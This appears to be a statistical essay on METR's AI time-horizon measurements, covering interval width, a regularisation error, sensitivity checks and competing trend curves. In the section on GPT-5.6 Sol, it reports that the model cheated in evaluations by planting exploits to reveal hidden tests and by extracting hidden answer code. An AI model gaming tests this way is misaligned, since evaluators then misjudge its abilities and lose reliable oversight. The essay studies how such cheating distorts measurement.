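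The interval is so wide because the suite has too few hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and only 5 take 16 hours or more. Failures matter as much as successes in locating a horizon, but of the 19 tasks Cotra counts as longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and always failed only five. If a bootstrap sample leaves out most of the hard tasks, the fitted curve barely declines and crosses 50% at a very long task length. This is why the upper end of the interval is 5.5 times the estimate, while the lower end is a little under half of it.

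Adding long tasks reduces the uncertainty. The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, and the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. However, people had completed only 5 of the 31 under timed conditions, compared with 6 of the 14 before. The other 26 have estimated lengths, which the bootstrap treats as exact, so the gain in certainty is smaller than the new interval suggests. The even longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November will also need human completion times.

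Estimates for earlier frontier models also rested on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) used METR's published task lengths and counted only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for frontier models at the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but its estimated horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours, which lowered the whole fitted curve. A few more successes in that range would have noticeably raised its estimated horizon.

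### The regularisation error

Opus 4.6 first appeared on the chart on 20 February 2026 with a horizon of about 14.5 hours. Eleven days later, METR corrected this to 11 hours and 59 minutes without rerunning the model.

The correction removed the penalty on steep curves. METR meant to choose the horizon $h$ and slope $b$ that made the observed results most likely. Instead, the code maximised

$$C\sum_t w_t\,\ell_t(h,b) - b^2, \qquad C=10,$$

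where $\ell_t$ is the log-likelihood of the model's results on task $t$ and $w_t$ is the weight of that task. Subtracting $b^2$ is a form of regularisation, a common way to keep a statistical fit from taking extreme values. METR's correction sets $C$ to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

A shallower curve raises some horizons and lowers others. A strong model's curve crosses 50% at a length longer than most of the tasks, and flattening the curve moves that crossing to even longer tasks. For a weak model, the crossing moves to shorter tasks. The penalty therefore tended to raise the newest horizons and lower the oldest, which would make progress look slightly faster than it was. METR calculated its January doubling times before the correction, so they are probably a little too short.

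Anyone with the run table could have found this error by fitting the curve without the penalty. Barry then tested whether other choices in the analysis mattered as much. Checking some of them requires more than the run table.

| Change to the method | Effect on 50% horizons | What a reader needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the penalty | Opus 4.6 falls from about 14.5 hours to 12 | Run table and fitting code |
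| Use another type of success curve | Recent models fall by up to 35% | Run table |
| Leave out the public tasks | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to 7.2; most others change by 5–10% | Run table and a list of public tasks |
| Cap human times at eight hours | Recent models fall by 10–15% | Run table |
| Correct for noise in human times | Opus 4.6 falls by about 25–40%, with great uncertainty | Every timed human attempt, and a label for each estimated time |
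| Drop the shortest tasks, or weight all tasks equally | Changes of less than 10% | Run table and task families |

Public tasks make up only 15% of the suite, but leaving them out cuts Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%. Barry traced nearly all of this drop to RE-Bench. On four of its problems, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100% of runs, up from 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% for Opus 4.5. Public answers could have leaked into the training data, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of these tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. Opus 4.6 also does well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere. Barry therefore suspects that the drop mostly reflects noise in an estimate based on so few tasks.

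Barry concludes that reasonable choices generally keep the horizons inside the published intervals. That's true of most changes on their own, but they mostly lower recent horizons, and their effects can add up. When Barry corrected for noise in the human times and left out the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon came out between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes, depending on the curve, which is right at the bottom of the published interval. So 12 hours is better read as a fairly high estimate than as the middle of the plausible range.

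### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

None of Barry's changes alter the success column. The values in that column can also be disputed, as METR (2026) found in its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June.

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods that the task forbids, to get a better result. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested with ReAct, a simple harness in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools.

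There are three obvious ways to score such runs. The middle column of the table shows each one applied to an invented task with six runs. The model cheats in three of them, and in the other three it succeeds twice and fails once. The last column gives the horizons that METR calculated for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate on the invented task | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
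| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 33% | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Discard the run | 67% | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | 83% | Over 270 hours |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than four and a half doublings. At 131 days per doubling, this gap between scoring rules equals about 20 months of progress.

Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating runs also affects the estimate, because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that most influence the time horizon. The upper end of the horizon's uncertainty interval is 11,400 hours, or nearly six years of full-time work, although no task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours.

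METR's standard rule is the easiest to defend, because it measures what a model achieves within the rules. But it assumes that the model could not have honestly solved the tasks it cheated on. The result also depends on both the model's ability and its tendency to cheat, which METR believes can vary with the harness's prompts and the wording of the task. If OpenAI trained its next model to cheat less, that model's horizon could rise without any gain in ability.

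METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Relying on the trend is reasonable for a safety assessment, but a data point whose plausibility depends partly on the trend can't also be independent evidence for it.

To recompute all three horizons, a reader would need the original result of every run and a label on each run that METR judged to be cheating. METR's review process produces this information. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, then several people check them and decide whether to change their scores.

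Readers would need the transcripts to check METR's judgements, whether to dispute a flag or to look for cheating that METR missed and so counted as success. But publishing every transcript would reveal the private tasks, and METR did this evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve the post. As a compromise, METR could publish the flags and reasons for every run, release the transcripts for public tasks, and let outside reviewers inspect the rest in confidence.

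### What a usable run record contains

A shared format for such records already exists. The EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever Datastore* defines a standard way to store results from leaderboards, papers and local test runs, so that people can compare and reuse results from different testing software. A common format is only useful if testers fill in the details that affect a score. In addition to the five columns at the start of this section, a usable record needs:

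- The model snapshot, meaning the exact version tested. On METR's original suite, two versions of GPT-4 released in the same year had horizons of 5.4 and 8.5 minutes.
- The date of the run, so that a reader can tell whether it came before or after a repair to the task or the software. METR's January revision changed 53 tasks.
- The harness version, including its prompts. METR slightly modified its harness for OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.
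- The budget of tokens (the units of text a model processes) and time, and how much of it the model used. This separates a wrong answer from an attempt that the limits cut short.
- The transcript, or a way for an outside reviewer to inspect it.
- The raw score, before anyone converts it to a pass or a fail.
- The pass threshold. With the raw score, it lets a reader move the pass mark and see how far the horizon shifts.
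- Any rescoring, with the original result, the new one and the reason for the change.

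## Which curves the points support

Once each model has a horizon and a release date, fitting the trend line takes very little work. Kwa and colleagues use ordinary least squares on the logarithm of the horizon. In base 2, the equation is

$$\log_2 h_i = \alpha + \beta d_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $h_i$ is the horizon of model $i$, $d_i$ is its release date in days, and $\varepsilon_i$ is how far the point lies above or below the line. The method chooses the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the sum of the squared distances $\varepsilon_i^2$ as small as possible, and the doubling time is $1/\beta$. The original paper's 207 days has a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days, which corresponds to growth of 2.9 to 4.6 times a year.

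The first and last points alone give a similar answer. From GPT-2's two seconds to o3's 110 minutes is 11.7 doublings, and the two announcements were 2,253 days apart, which makes 193 days per doubling. That count starts in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2. Epoch AI dates the largest version of GPT-2 to November 2019, and starting there gives 170 days. Points at either end of the period influence a slope the most, so such details matter more for GPT-2 than for a model in the middle, although the other points reduce the effect in a full regression. METR (2026) reports in a note on limitations that the slope is much the same whether GPT-2's horizon is half a second or three seconds.

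The slope matters far more to a forecast than the height of the line. In one example, Kwa and colleagues start from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, which puts a month-long horizon about 4.8 years away. Halving o1's horizon would add 0.6 years to that forecast, while doubling the doubling time would add 4.8.

### What the fit assumes

Least squares will produce a slope from any set of points. That slope is trustworthy only if the points scatter around a straight line, their errors are independent and similar in size, and the points are a fair sample of frontier models.

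The errors aren't independent, because all the models attempt the same tasks. If the two-hour tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model that can attempt them looks better. These errors mostly move the whole line up or down, which is why Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single point. A bigger problem is that successive models from one company often share training data and methods. Four strong results in a row may reflect one good idea, but the textbook formula for the slope's uncertainty would treat them as four separate pieces of evidence. METR's bootstrap accounts for the shared tasks by resampling them and refitting the line each time. But for the headline interval, METR keeps the list of models fixed and assumes that a straight line is the right shape.

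The errors also differ in size. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 3.6 doublings wide, and GPT-4's is 2.1. A fit that weights each point by the inverse of its variance would give Opus 4.6 a third of GPT-4's weight. Ordinary least squares weights them equally, and Opus 4.6 has a lot of leverage because it sits at the end of the series. Kwa and colleagues found little difference between weighted and ordinary fits, but they compared them in 2025, before the newest models' wider intervals.

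METR and Epoch AI fit their lines only to record-setting models. If two models are equally capable and one gets a lucky measurement, only the lucky one is sure to be included, so the line tends to sit slightly above the true frontier. A constant bias would not change the slope. But if companies release more models each year, there are more chances for a lucky result, so the bias grows and the line becomes steeper than it should be.

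Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checks for this kind of problem by selecting the data in four ways: record-setters only, the main numbered releases of three large companies, the best score available on each day, and a version of the daily series that interpolates between records. Its broad conclusions were the same for all four, so they probably don't result from the selection of records.

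METR's coverage also limits which models appear in the data. In January 2026 it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because companies had withdrawn some and partly because others had been far from the frontier. In May its chart had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3, and METR warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models. The points for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 still come from the original task suite, so the line through the full series combines results from two sets of tasks.

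### How far back to start

Kwa and colleagues first measured models from 2023 and 2024 and found a doubling time of about six months. When they dropped the 2023 models, it fell to about three months. They concluded that no extrapolation from such a short series would be robust, so they wrote 66 very short tasks to measure GPT-2 and GPT-3 and extended the series back to 2019.

For $n$ evenly spaced points over a period of length $L$, with scatter $\sigma$ around the line, the standard error of the slope is roughly

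$$\frac{\sigma}{L}\sqrt{\frac{12}{n}}.$$

Halving the window halves both $L$ and $n$, so the error in the slope becomes 2.8 times as large. A longer window gives a more precise slope, but it assumes that the pace in 2019 is still evidence about the pace in 2027.

Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 with an estimated horizon of 320 minutes. The table projects that horizon two years forward at each of METR's three rates.

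| Start of the fit | Days per doubling | Doublings in two years | Horizon in November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 | 3.7 | 70 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 | 5.6 | 255 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 | 8.2 | 1,600 hours |

Seventy hours is less than two working weeks, and 1,600 hours is most of a working year. The choice of starting date changes the forecast far more than the measurement error in Opus 4.5's horizon does.

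Fits over short windows are also more sensitive to changes in the tasks. When METR revised its suite, keeping many of the same tasks, the doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. This was because the estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%.

### Did the slope change in 2024?

Starting the fit in 2024 makes sense if something about AI progress changed around then. Kwa and colleagues noticed that o3 lay above their long-run trend ($p = 0.006$). They suggested that, if the faster growth continued, a change-point analysis could be used to search for dates at which the slope changes.

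Epoch AI searched for a break in the trend of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). From 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, it kept the 17 that had set a new record. It then fitted two straight lines joined at a break, tried 5,000 possible dates for the break, and chose the one with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, which is the source of the claim that progress became about 90% faster.

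Two joined lines will always fit at least as well as one, since they can lie end to end. A test therefore has to ask whether the improvement is larger than noise would produce. If someone names the date in advance, the usual tool is the Chow test, which in its standard form fits a separate line on each side of the date:

$$F = \frac{(R_1 - R_2)/2}{R_2/(n-4)}.$$

$R_1$ is the sum of squared errors around a single line, $R_2$ is the sum around the two lines, and $n$ is the number of points. When the true trend is one straight line, large values of $F$ are rare, and standard tables give the probabilities.

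Those tables no longer apply if the analyst tries many dates and keeps the one with the largest $F$, because random scatter nearly always contains a stretch that looks like a bend. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Neighbouring break dates share almost all their data, so trying 5,000 of them counts as far fewer than 5,000 independent tests, but more than one. For a fair test, the analyst can generate many artificial series with a straight trend and the same amount of scatter, run the full search on each, and check how often the largest $F$ is at least as large as the one from the real data.

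Epoch AI compared the fits using the AIC and the BIC rather than the Chow test. Both scores fall as the fit gets closer and rise with each extra parameter, so lower is better. Adding the break lowered the AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and the BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. These figures count the break date as one ordinary parameter, which is probably too small a penalty for a date found by searching. With 17 points, the BIC adds $\ln 17$, or about 2.8, per parameter, so counting one more would cut the break's advantage from 3.4 to 0.6, which is almost nothing. Its advantage on the AIC would fall from 5.2 to 3.2.

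Epoch AI also redrew the data 2,000 times, choosing the break again each time. The version with a break had the better AIC in 90% of the draws and the better BIC in about 80%. So a speed-up is likely, but its size and date are much less certain than the headline suggests. The 90% interval for the ratio of the two slopes is 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI says the METR data support this finding, with growth speeding up by 40%, but the break in those data is in October 2024, after that interval ends.

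*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems judge research experiments, considers every model release date that leaves at least three models on each side and puts the break where $F$ is largest, in December 2025. It selects the date again in each draw, so its interval for the doubling time after the break includes the uncertainty about when the change happened. But the shaded bands on its chart leave that uncertainty out because they keep the date fixed.

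Another approach is to split the models by a known cause instead of searching for the date when the trend changed. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, in September 2024. Epoch AI fitted separate straight lines to reasoning models and other models, and this split did best on three of four measures of capability. Reasoning models had an initial jump and then a slope two to three times as steep as that of other models. On the ECI, Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models gain 14 points a year and other models gain 6.

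Separating reasoning models from other models is easier to defend than choosing a break date by scanning possible dates, though the analysts had already seen how well reasoning models did before they tried it. Epoch AI adds that companies also increased reinforcement learning and the computing power used to answer questions in the same months, so the label "reasoning" covers several changes. A single straight line fit best on the fourth measure, which is built from a coding benchmark that allows only five submissions and no outside tools. That series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily miss a break.

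A change in slope may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* (2026) argues that companies were catching up on reinforcement learning, and that growth would return to a doubling every seven months once this training took up a large share of their computing budgets. Two years at 3.5 months per doubling would make horizons about ten times longer than under the old trend, and that ratio would hold after growth slowed. In that case, the slope since 2024 would describe 2024 and 2025 correctly but overestimate horizons in 2028.

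### Curves that bend upwards

When Epoch AI looked for a break in the trend, it compared two lines only with a single straight line, and it says it left the comparison with smooth curves for later. Two lines would also fit a gradually accelerating trend better than one.

The most dramatic smooth alternative is a hyperbola,

$$h(t) = \frac{A}{(t_1 - t)^q},$$

which becomes infinite at the date $t_1$. If $q = 1$, the horizon doubles whenever the remaining time halves, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Growth of this kind arises when progress feeds back into itself, for instance if AI systems speed up AI research. There is also an argument from the definition of the horizon. An AI that could do any task an expert can, however long, would have an infinite horizon, so Kwa and colleagues expect the trend to become faster than exponential if anyone ever builds such a system.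 Infinity need not be taken literally. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that people who use such models typically expect them to stop matching reality at some point before $t_1$, and that a hyperbola could still hold over a very large range of capability before it fails.

Kwa and colleagues compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic fits for models from 2019 to early 2025. The exponential had an $R^2$ of at least 0.96, so it explained at least 96% of the variation in log horizons, and the other two fitted poorly. Growth was clearly not linear, since horizons rose by about half a minute in three years, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to about 36 seconds for GPT-3.5, and then by an hour and a half in the next three.

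In August 2025, an online writer fitted a hyperbola to METR's data and got a much smaller error than with an exponential. On the hyperbola, the horizon would become infinite between late 2025 and late 2026, depending on $q$. The writer published the code, and a reader found that it fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms, then measured both errors on the horizons.

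Fitting a curve in minutes rather than logarithms makes it depend mostly on the last few models. If a curve misses every horizon by 20%, the misses are all equal on a logarithmic scale. In minutes, on METR's original estimates, the miss is about 1 for GPT-4 and 27 for GPT-5, so after squaring, GPT-5 counts about 650 times as much. With $q = 2$, the total error was 0.21 for the hyperbola and 1.29 for the exponential. When the reader fitted the exponential in the same way as the hyperbola, its error fell to 0.11, about half the hyperbola's. When fitted to the logarithms, the hyperbola did much worse than either version of the exponential, and the writer accepted the correction.

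The same reader tried a double exponential, in which the logarithm of the horizon grows exponentially. This curve was almost indistinguishable from the plain exponential over the existing data, but it predicts far faster growth later. Mild acceleration is much harder to rule out than a hyperbola, and forecasts depend heavily on whether growth is accelerating. According to METR, the AI Futures Project's forecasting model has a single parameter for how fast the growth in horizons accelerates, and changing it can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer anywhere from 2028 to 2050.

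### Curves with a ceiling

Growth in the real world usually runs into a limit eventually. The standard model of this is the logistic curve, also known as a sigmoid or S-curve. It follows

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = ky\left(1-\frac{y}{K}\right),$$

where $K$ is the ceiling. While $y$ is small compared with $K$, the bracket is close to 1 and the growth is practically exponential. (This logistic curve describes horizons over time and has nothing to do with the one that METR fits to success rates.)

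If we measure time from the moment when $y$ reaches half its ceiling, the solution and its matching exponential are

$$y(t) = \frac{K e^{kt}}{1+e^{kt}}, \qquad y_{\exp}(t) = K e^{kt}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{y}{y_{\exp}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{kt}} = 1-\frac{y}{K}.$$

The logistic curve is lower than the exponential by a percentage equal to the share of its ceiling it has reached, so at one tenth of the ceiling it is 10% lower. The table gives the gap in doublings, and in days at METR's doubling rate since 2023.

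| Share of the ceiling reached | Doublings behind the exponential | Delay at 131 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 2 days |
| 10% | 0.15 | 20 days |
| 25% | 0.42 | 54 days |
| 50% | 1 | 131 days |
| 75% | 2 | 262 days |

METR's error bars have usually extended about one doubling in each direction, so a single point could be halfway to a ceiling before it stood out from an exponential. For example, horizons might follow a logistic curve with a ceiling of 53 hours, ten times the estimate for Opus 4.5. The exponential that matches the curve's early growth would give Opus 4.5 a horizon of 356 minutes instead of 320, and both values are well within its interval of 170 to 729. The slope is hardly more informative, since the doubling time would have lengthened only from 131 days to 146, and METR's interval for it is 107 to 161. The logistic would reach half its ceiling about 14 months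 later, in January 2027. It would then give 27 hours and the exponential 53, but METR considers its January 2026 suite unreliable above 16 hours.

METR rejects logistic curves as a poor fit because there is no evidence of a slowdown, and adds that small differences in early data can produce wildly different ceilings. METR is right about the ceilings but not quite right about the fit. A logistic with a very high ceiling is indistinguishable from an exponential, so it can't fit the data noticeably worse. The problem is that nearly any sufficiently high ceiling fits about equally well.

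In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a sigmoid to 15 of METR's record-setting models. Its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down, fell on 6 June 2025. The sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, which corresponds to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes.

This comparison has the same flaw as the one with the hyperbola. It measures error in minutes, which the sigmoid was fitted to minimise, whereas METR's line was fitted to minimise error in logarithms. The sigmoid also has three parameters to the exponential's two, and both errors are measured on the data used for fitting. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that curves with different loss functions aren't directly comparable and that the extra parameters make the comparison with METR's exponential less than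 rigorous.

The implied ceiling is also very low. A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. METR originally estimated horizons of 94 minutes for o3 (April 2025) and 109 minutes for Grok 4 (July 2025), so the ceiling must be around 200 minutes. In December 2025, METR published a horizon of 289 minutes on the same suite for Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 models.

Ge and colleagues are more convincing when they explain why an exponential might be an illusion. They treat a model's horizon as its base ability multiplied by a boost from reasoning, each with its own S-curve. They prove that a product of staggered S-curves grows exponentially at first, slows as its components level off one by one, and goes flat after the last. In their fit, the inflection point is November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. Those dates are subject to the weaknesses of the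 data, but the mechanism is plausible and fits what Epoch AI found about reasoning models. Under this mechanism, steady growth depends on a supply of new techniques. Ge and colleagues accept that breakthroughs have been common over the past decade and that continued exponential growth is plausible. They present the sigmoid as a demonstration of how fragile the forecasts are, and it supports that point better than it supports a plateau.

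### Four curves through the same data

A fairer comparison would fit every curve in the same way and penalise none for its scale. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, comes closest to this. Moss uses a Bayesian form of item response theory to estimate task difficulty, model ability and the path of ability over time jointly from the individual results. Like Nguyen and Fithian, Moss lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

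Moss tried four paths for ability. A linear path has two parameters and corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. A quadratic path and a power law have three parameters each and allow the growth to accelerate. A saturating path has four parameters and levels off. All four fitted about equally well, differing by at most about six points on the main score, which measures how well a model predicts single observations left out of the fit.

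The paths then diverge. The table shows when each path reaches a 50% horizon of one month of human work and when it reaches 125 years, which Moss links to the AI Futures Project's automated programmer. Brackets show 95% credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals.

| Path of ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
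| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The three growing paths reach the first threshold within ten months of one another, but they reach the second more than two and a half years apart. Each interval is calculated as if its path were correct, so none includes the largest uncertainty, the choice of path. Moss also warns that all the intervals are too narrow because the model treats the human times as exact. A path with a singularity was even less informative, since its estimated date barely moved from Moss's initial assumption.

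A METR researcher replied that the data go back to 2019 and that the curved paths would probably fit the early part badly, except for a power law close to a straight line. Moss then refitted all four paths to the combined data, and their scores were even closer, within about three points of each other. The early models added a visible kink that no single smooth path fit well. Moss did not try a path with a break, partly because each run took so long.

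The method favours a tie between curves because leaving out one result at a time tests whether a curve can fill a gap in the middle of the data, and any reasonable curve can do that. Forecasting later models from earlier ones is a harder test and separates curves better. Still, Moss's conclusion agrees with the algebra of the logistic and with the double exponential that looked like a plain exponential. Existing points can rule out linear growth and probably a sharp hyperbola, but not mild acceleration or a ceiling some way above the newest models.

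Moss also claims that METR's 80% horizons are too long by roughly a factor of ten, because the hardest tasks of a given length lower the average success rate. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, so this question is far from settled. The answer affects the height of the line much more than its shape. In Moss's linear version, the stricter definition delays a month-long horizon at 80% success by 20 months, from February 2029 to October 2030.

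### Why keep a single exponential?

Although the points allow many curves, Kwa and colleagues defend the single exponential for its simplicity. With only two parameters, it explained at least 96% of the variation across their 12 frontier models. Each alternative adds a parameter, such as a ceiling, the date of a singularity or the date of a break, that can't be estimated precisely from so few points. A more flexible curve would follow the noise more closely and might well predict worse.

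Most of the disputes over the curve's shape also have little effect on the long-run average growth rate. From GPT-2 to Opus 4.5, horizons grew nearly 10,000-fold, or about 13 doublings. That averages a little over six months per doubling, whether horizons grew at a constant rate or slowly at first and faster later. In its note, METR calls the long-run slope and the date at which the line reaches one month of work the most important numbers in the paper, and it gives little weight to any individual horizon.

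A straight line on a logarithmic axis is also easy to prove wrong. It gives a single value for each future date, so a run of models above or below it is easy to spot. A logistic curve with a free ceiling is harder to disprove because moving the ceiling can make it fit almost any result.

These are good reasons to use an exponential as a description and a baseline, but they don't justify its narrow error bars. Kwa and colleagues state that their projected dates for a month-long horizon leave out their main sources of uncertainty, which are future changes in the trend and doubts about how realistic the tasks are. Anyone quoting a doubling time should therefore give the starting date, the rule for choosing models and the doubling time over at least one other period. For example, "about 196 days since 2019 and 131 since 2023" shows that the pace may have changed.

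## How trend lines have fared on later data

Analysts who fit a curve to past scores have already seen those scores, so they can end up choosing the starting date, models and curve shape that make the fit look best. A close fit to old scores is therefore weak evidence that the curve will predict new ones. A stricter test is to fit the curve using only scores available by a certain date, then predict later scores, with an interval around each prediction so that it can fail. Statisticians call this out-of-sample testing, or hindcasting when the later scores are already known.

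The predictions should also be compared with a simple baseline. Outperforming a forecast of no progress proves little, because AI scores have risen for years and almost any rising line will do so.

### What older technologies teach

The costs of manufactured goods have been recorded for much longer than AI scores. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected cost and production figures for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They used the data to test six proposed laws of how costs fall. Under the general form of Moore's law, costs fall exponentially with time. Under Wright's law, costs fall by the same percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. The other four laws were variants and combinations of these two.

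For each year in each series, Nagy and colleagues fitted every law to the earlier data only and then forecast the later costs. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A law proposed by the economist William Nordhaus, which combines the two, fitted past data well, but its errors on later data were so large and erratic that they dropped it from the final comparison. Another combined law did worse on long-range forecasts, and they attribute this to its extra parameter.

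Moore's and Wright's laws made nearly equally accurate forecasts because production usually grew exponentially, so time and cumulative production rose together. A later study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when one law's forecast was wrong, the other's was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. METR's line and the ECI likewise track the same models over the same years, so their agreement does not count as two independent confirmations.

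Extrapolations do not err in a consistent direction. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) reports that a fit to transistor counts up to 2014 produced intervals that covered all the data from 2014 to 2018. But in a comparison of methods across six energy technologies, every method tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred.

### How forecast errors grow

An ordinary regression treats each miss as temporary. If a model lands above the line, the next one is expected back on it. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, assume instead that shocks last. In their model, the logarithm of cost, $y_t$, is a random walk with drift:

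$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average yearly change, or drift, and $n_t$ is a random shock with standard deviation $K$. Each shock carries over into every later year, so the forecast starts from the latest observation rather than a fitted line and adds $\tau$ years of estimated drift.

Two errors build up over those $\tau$ years. The new shocks contribute a variance of $K^2\tau$. The drift is also only an estimate, from $m$ past yearly changes, and its error is multiplied by $\tau$, which contributes $K^2\tau^2/m$. Together they give

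$$\text{variance of the forecast error} = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

(If $K$ also has to be estimated from the same $m$ changes, the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated $K^2$, is larger by a factor of $(m-1)/(m-3)$.)

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 with a statistically significant improvement. Using six years of data at a time, they made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the forecast horizon $\tau$ much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they would be if yearly shocks were independent. Allowing each year's shock to carry over partly into the next accounted for the difference. Forecasts improved as the fitting window grew from 4 years to 16. At the longest horizons, progress was slightly slower than predicted.

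They also found that technologies that improve faster fluctuate more, with $K$ roughly equal to $0.02 + 0.76|\mu|$. METR's 207-day doubling time is a drift of 1.22 a year in natural logarithms, faster than anything in their data. Stretching the rule that far gives $K = 0.95$. With six years of history, a rough forecast for AI time horizons then looks like this:

| Years ahead | Growth at 207 days per doubling | 95% range from METR's interval for the slope | Random-walk range, one standard deviation either way |
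|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 times | 2.9 to 4.6 times | 1.2 to 9.5 times |
| 2 | 12 times | 8 to 21 times | 2.4 to 54 times |
| 3 | 39 times | 24 to 97 times | 5 to 290 times |

The intervals in the last column should contain the outcome only about two times in three, yet they are still far wider than those in the column before. The value of $K$ is borrowed, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. Regardless of the exact numbers, an interval for the slope understates the uncertainty in a forecast because it leaves out future shocks.

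Other parts of the method transfer less well. Farmer and Lafond could check their error bars because they had 53 technologies, while METR has one series of irregularly timed records. Time horizons are also noisy measurements, and a forecast that starts from the latest one includes all of its noise, whereas a fitted line averages some of it away. A cost series also needs a stable unit, and Farmer and Lafond give television sets as a bad example because the product improved so much. A task suite that changes between measurements causes the same problem.

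### METR's 2025 rate on later models

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out on 24 February 2025, shortly before METR published its trend, and has a horizon of 60 minutes on the January 2026 suite. The table projects that figure forward with no growth, with doubling every 207 days (METR's long-run rate), and with doubling every 143 days (the rate METR's 2025 paper gave for models from 2024). All horizons are in minutes.

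| Model | Measured horizon (95% interval) | No growth | 207 days | 143 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 214 (117 to 480) | 60 | 104 | 133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 320 (170 to 729) | 60 | 150 | 225 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 720 (318 to 3,960) | 60 | 191 | 321 |

The long-run rate gives much more accurate forecasts than assuming no growth, but they still fall below the intervals for all three models. They are too low by about one doubling for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, and by nearly two for Opus 4.6. Even a doubling time of 166 days, the fast end of METR's interval for the slope, gives only 254 minutes for Opus 4.6. Forecasts from the 143-day rate fall inside all three intervals, though only just for Opus 4.6. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every 97 days.

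The three misses are weaker evidence against the 207-day line than they appear, because all three forecasts start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated horizon, which has an interval of 32 to 106 minutes. If its true horizon was 106 minutes, the forecasts become 184, 264 and 338 minutes, all inside the measured intervals. A proper test would start from the fitted line's value at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release date and carry the line's uncertainty forward.

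Whether the trend appeared to hold at the end of 2025 also depended on which version of the task suite a reader used. On the original suite, METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at 56 minutes, so a 207-day doubling time predicts 97 minutes for GPT-5 and 140 for Opus 4.5. METR measured 138 minutes (68 to 281) and 289 minutes (110 to 1,268). Both forecasts are low but within the intervals, which fits METR's description of growth in 2025 as consistent with the historical trend.

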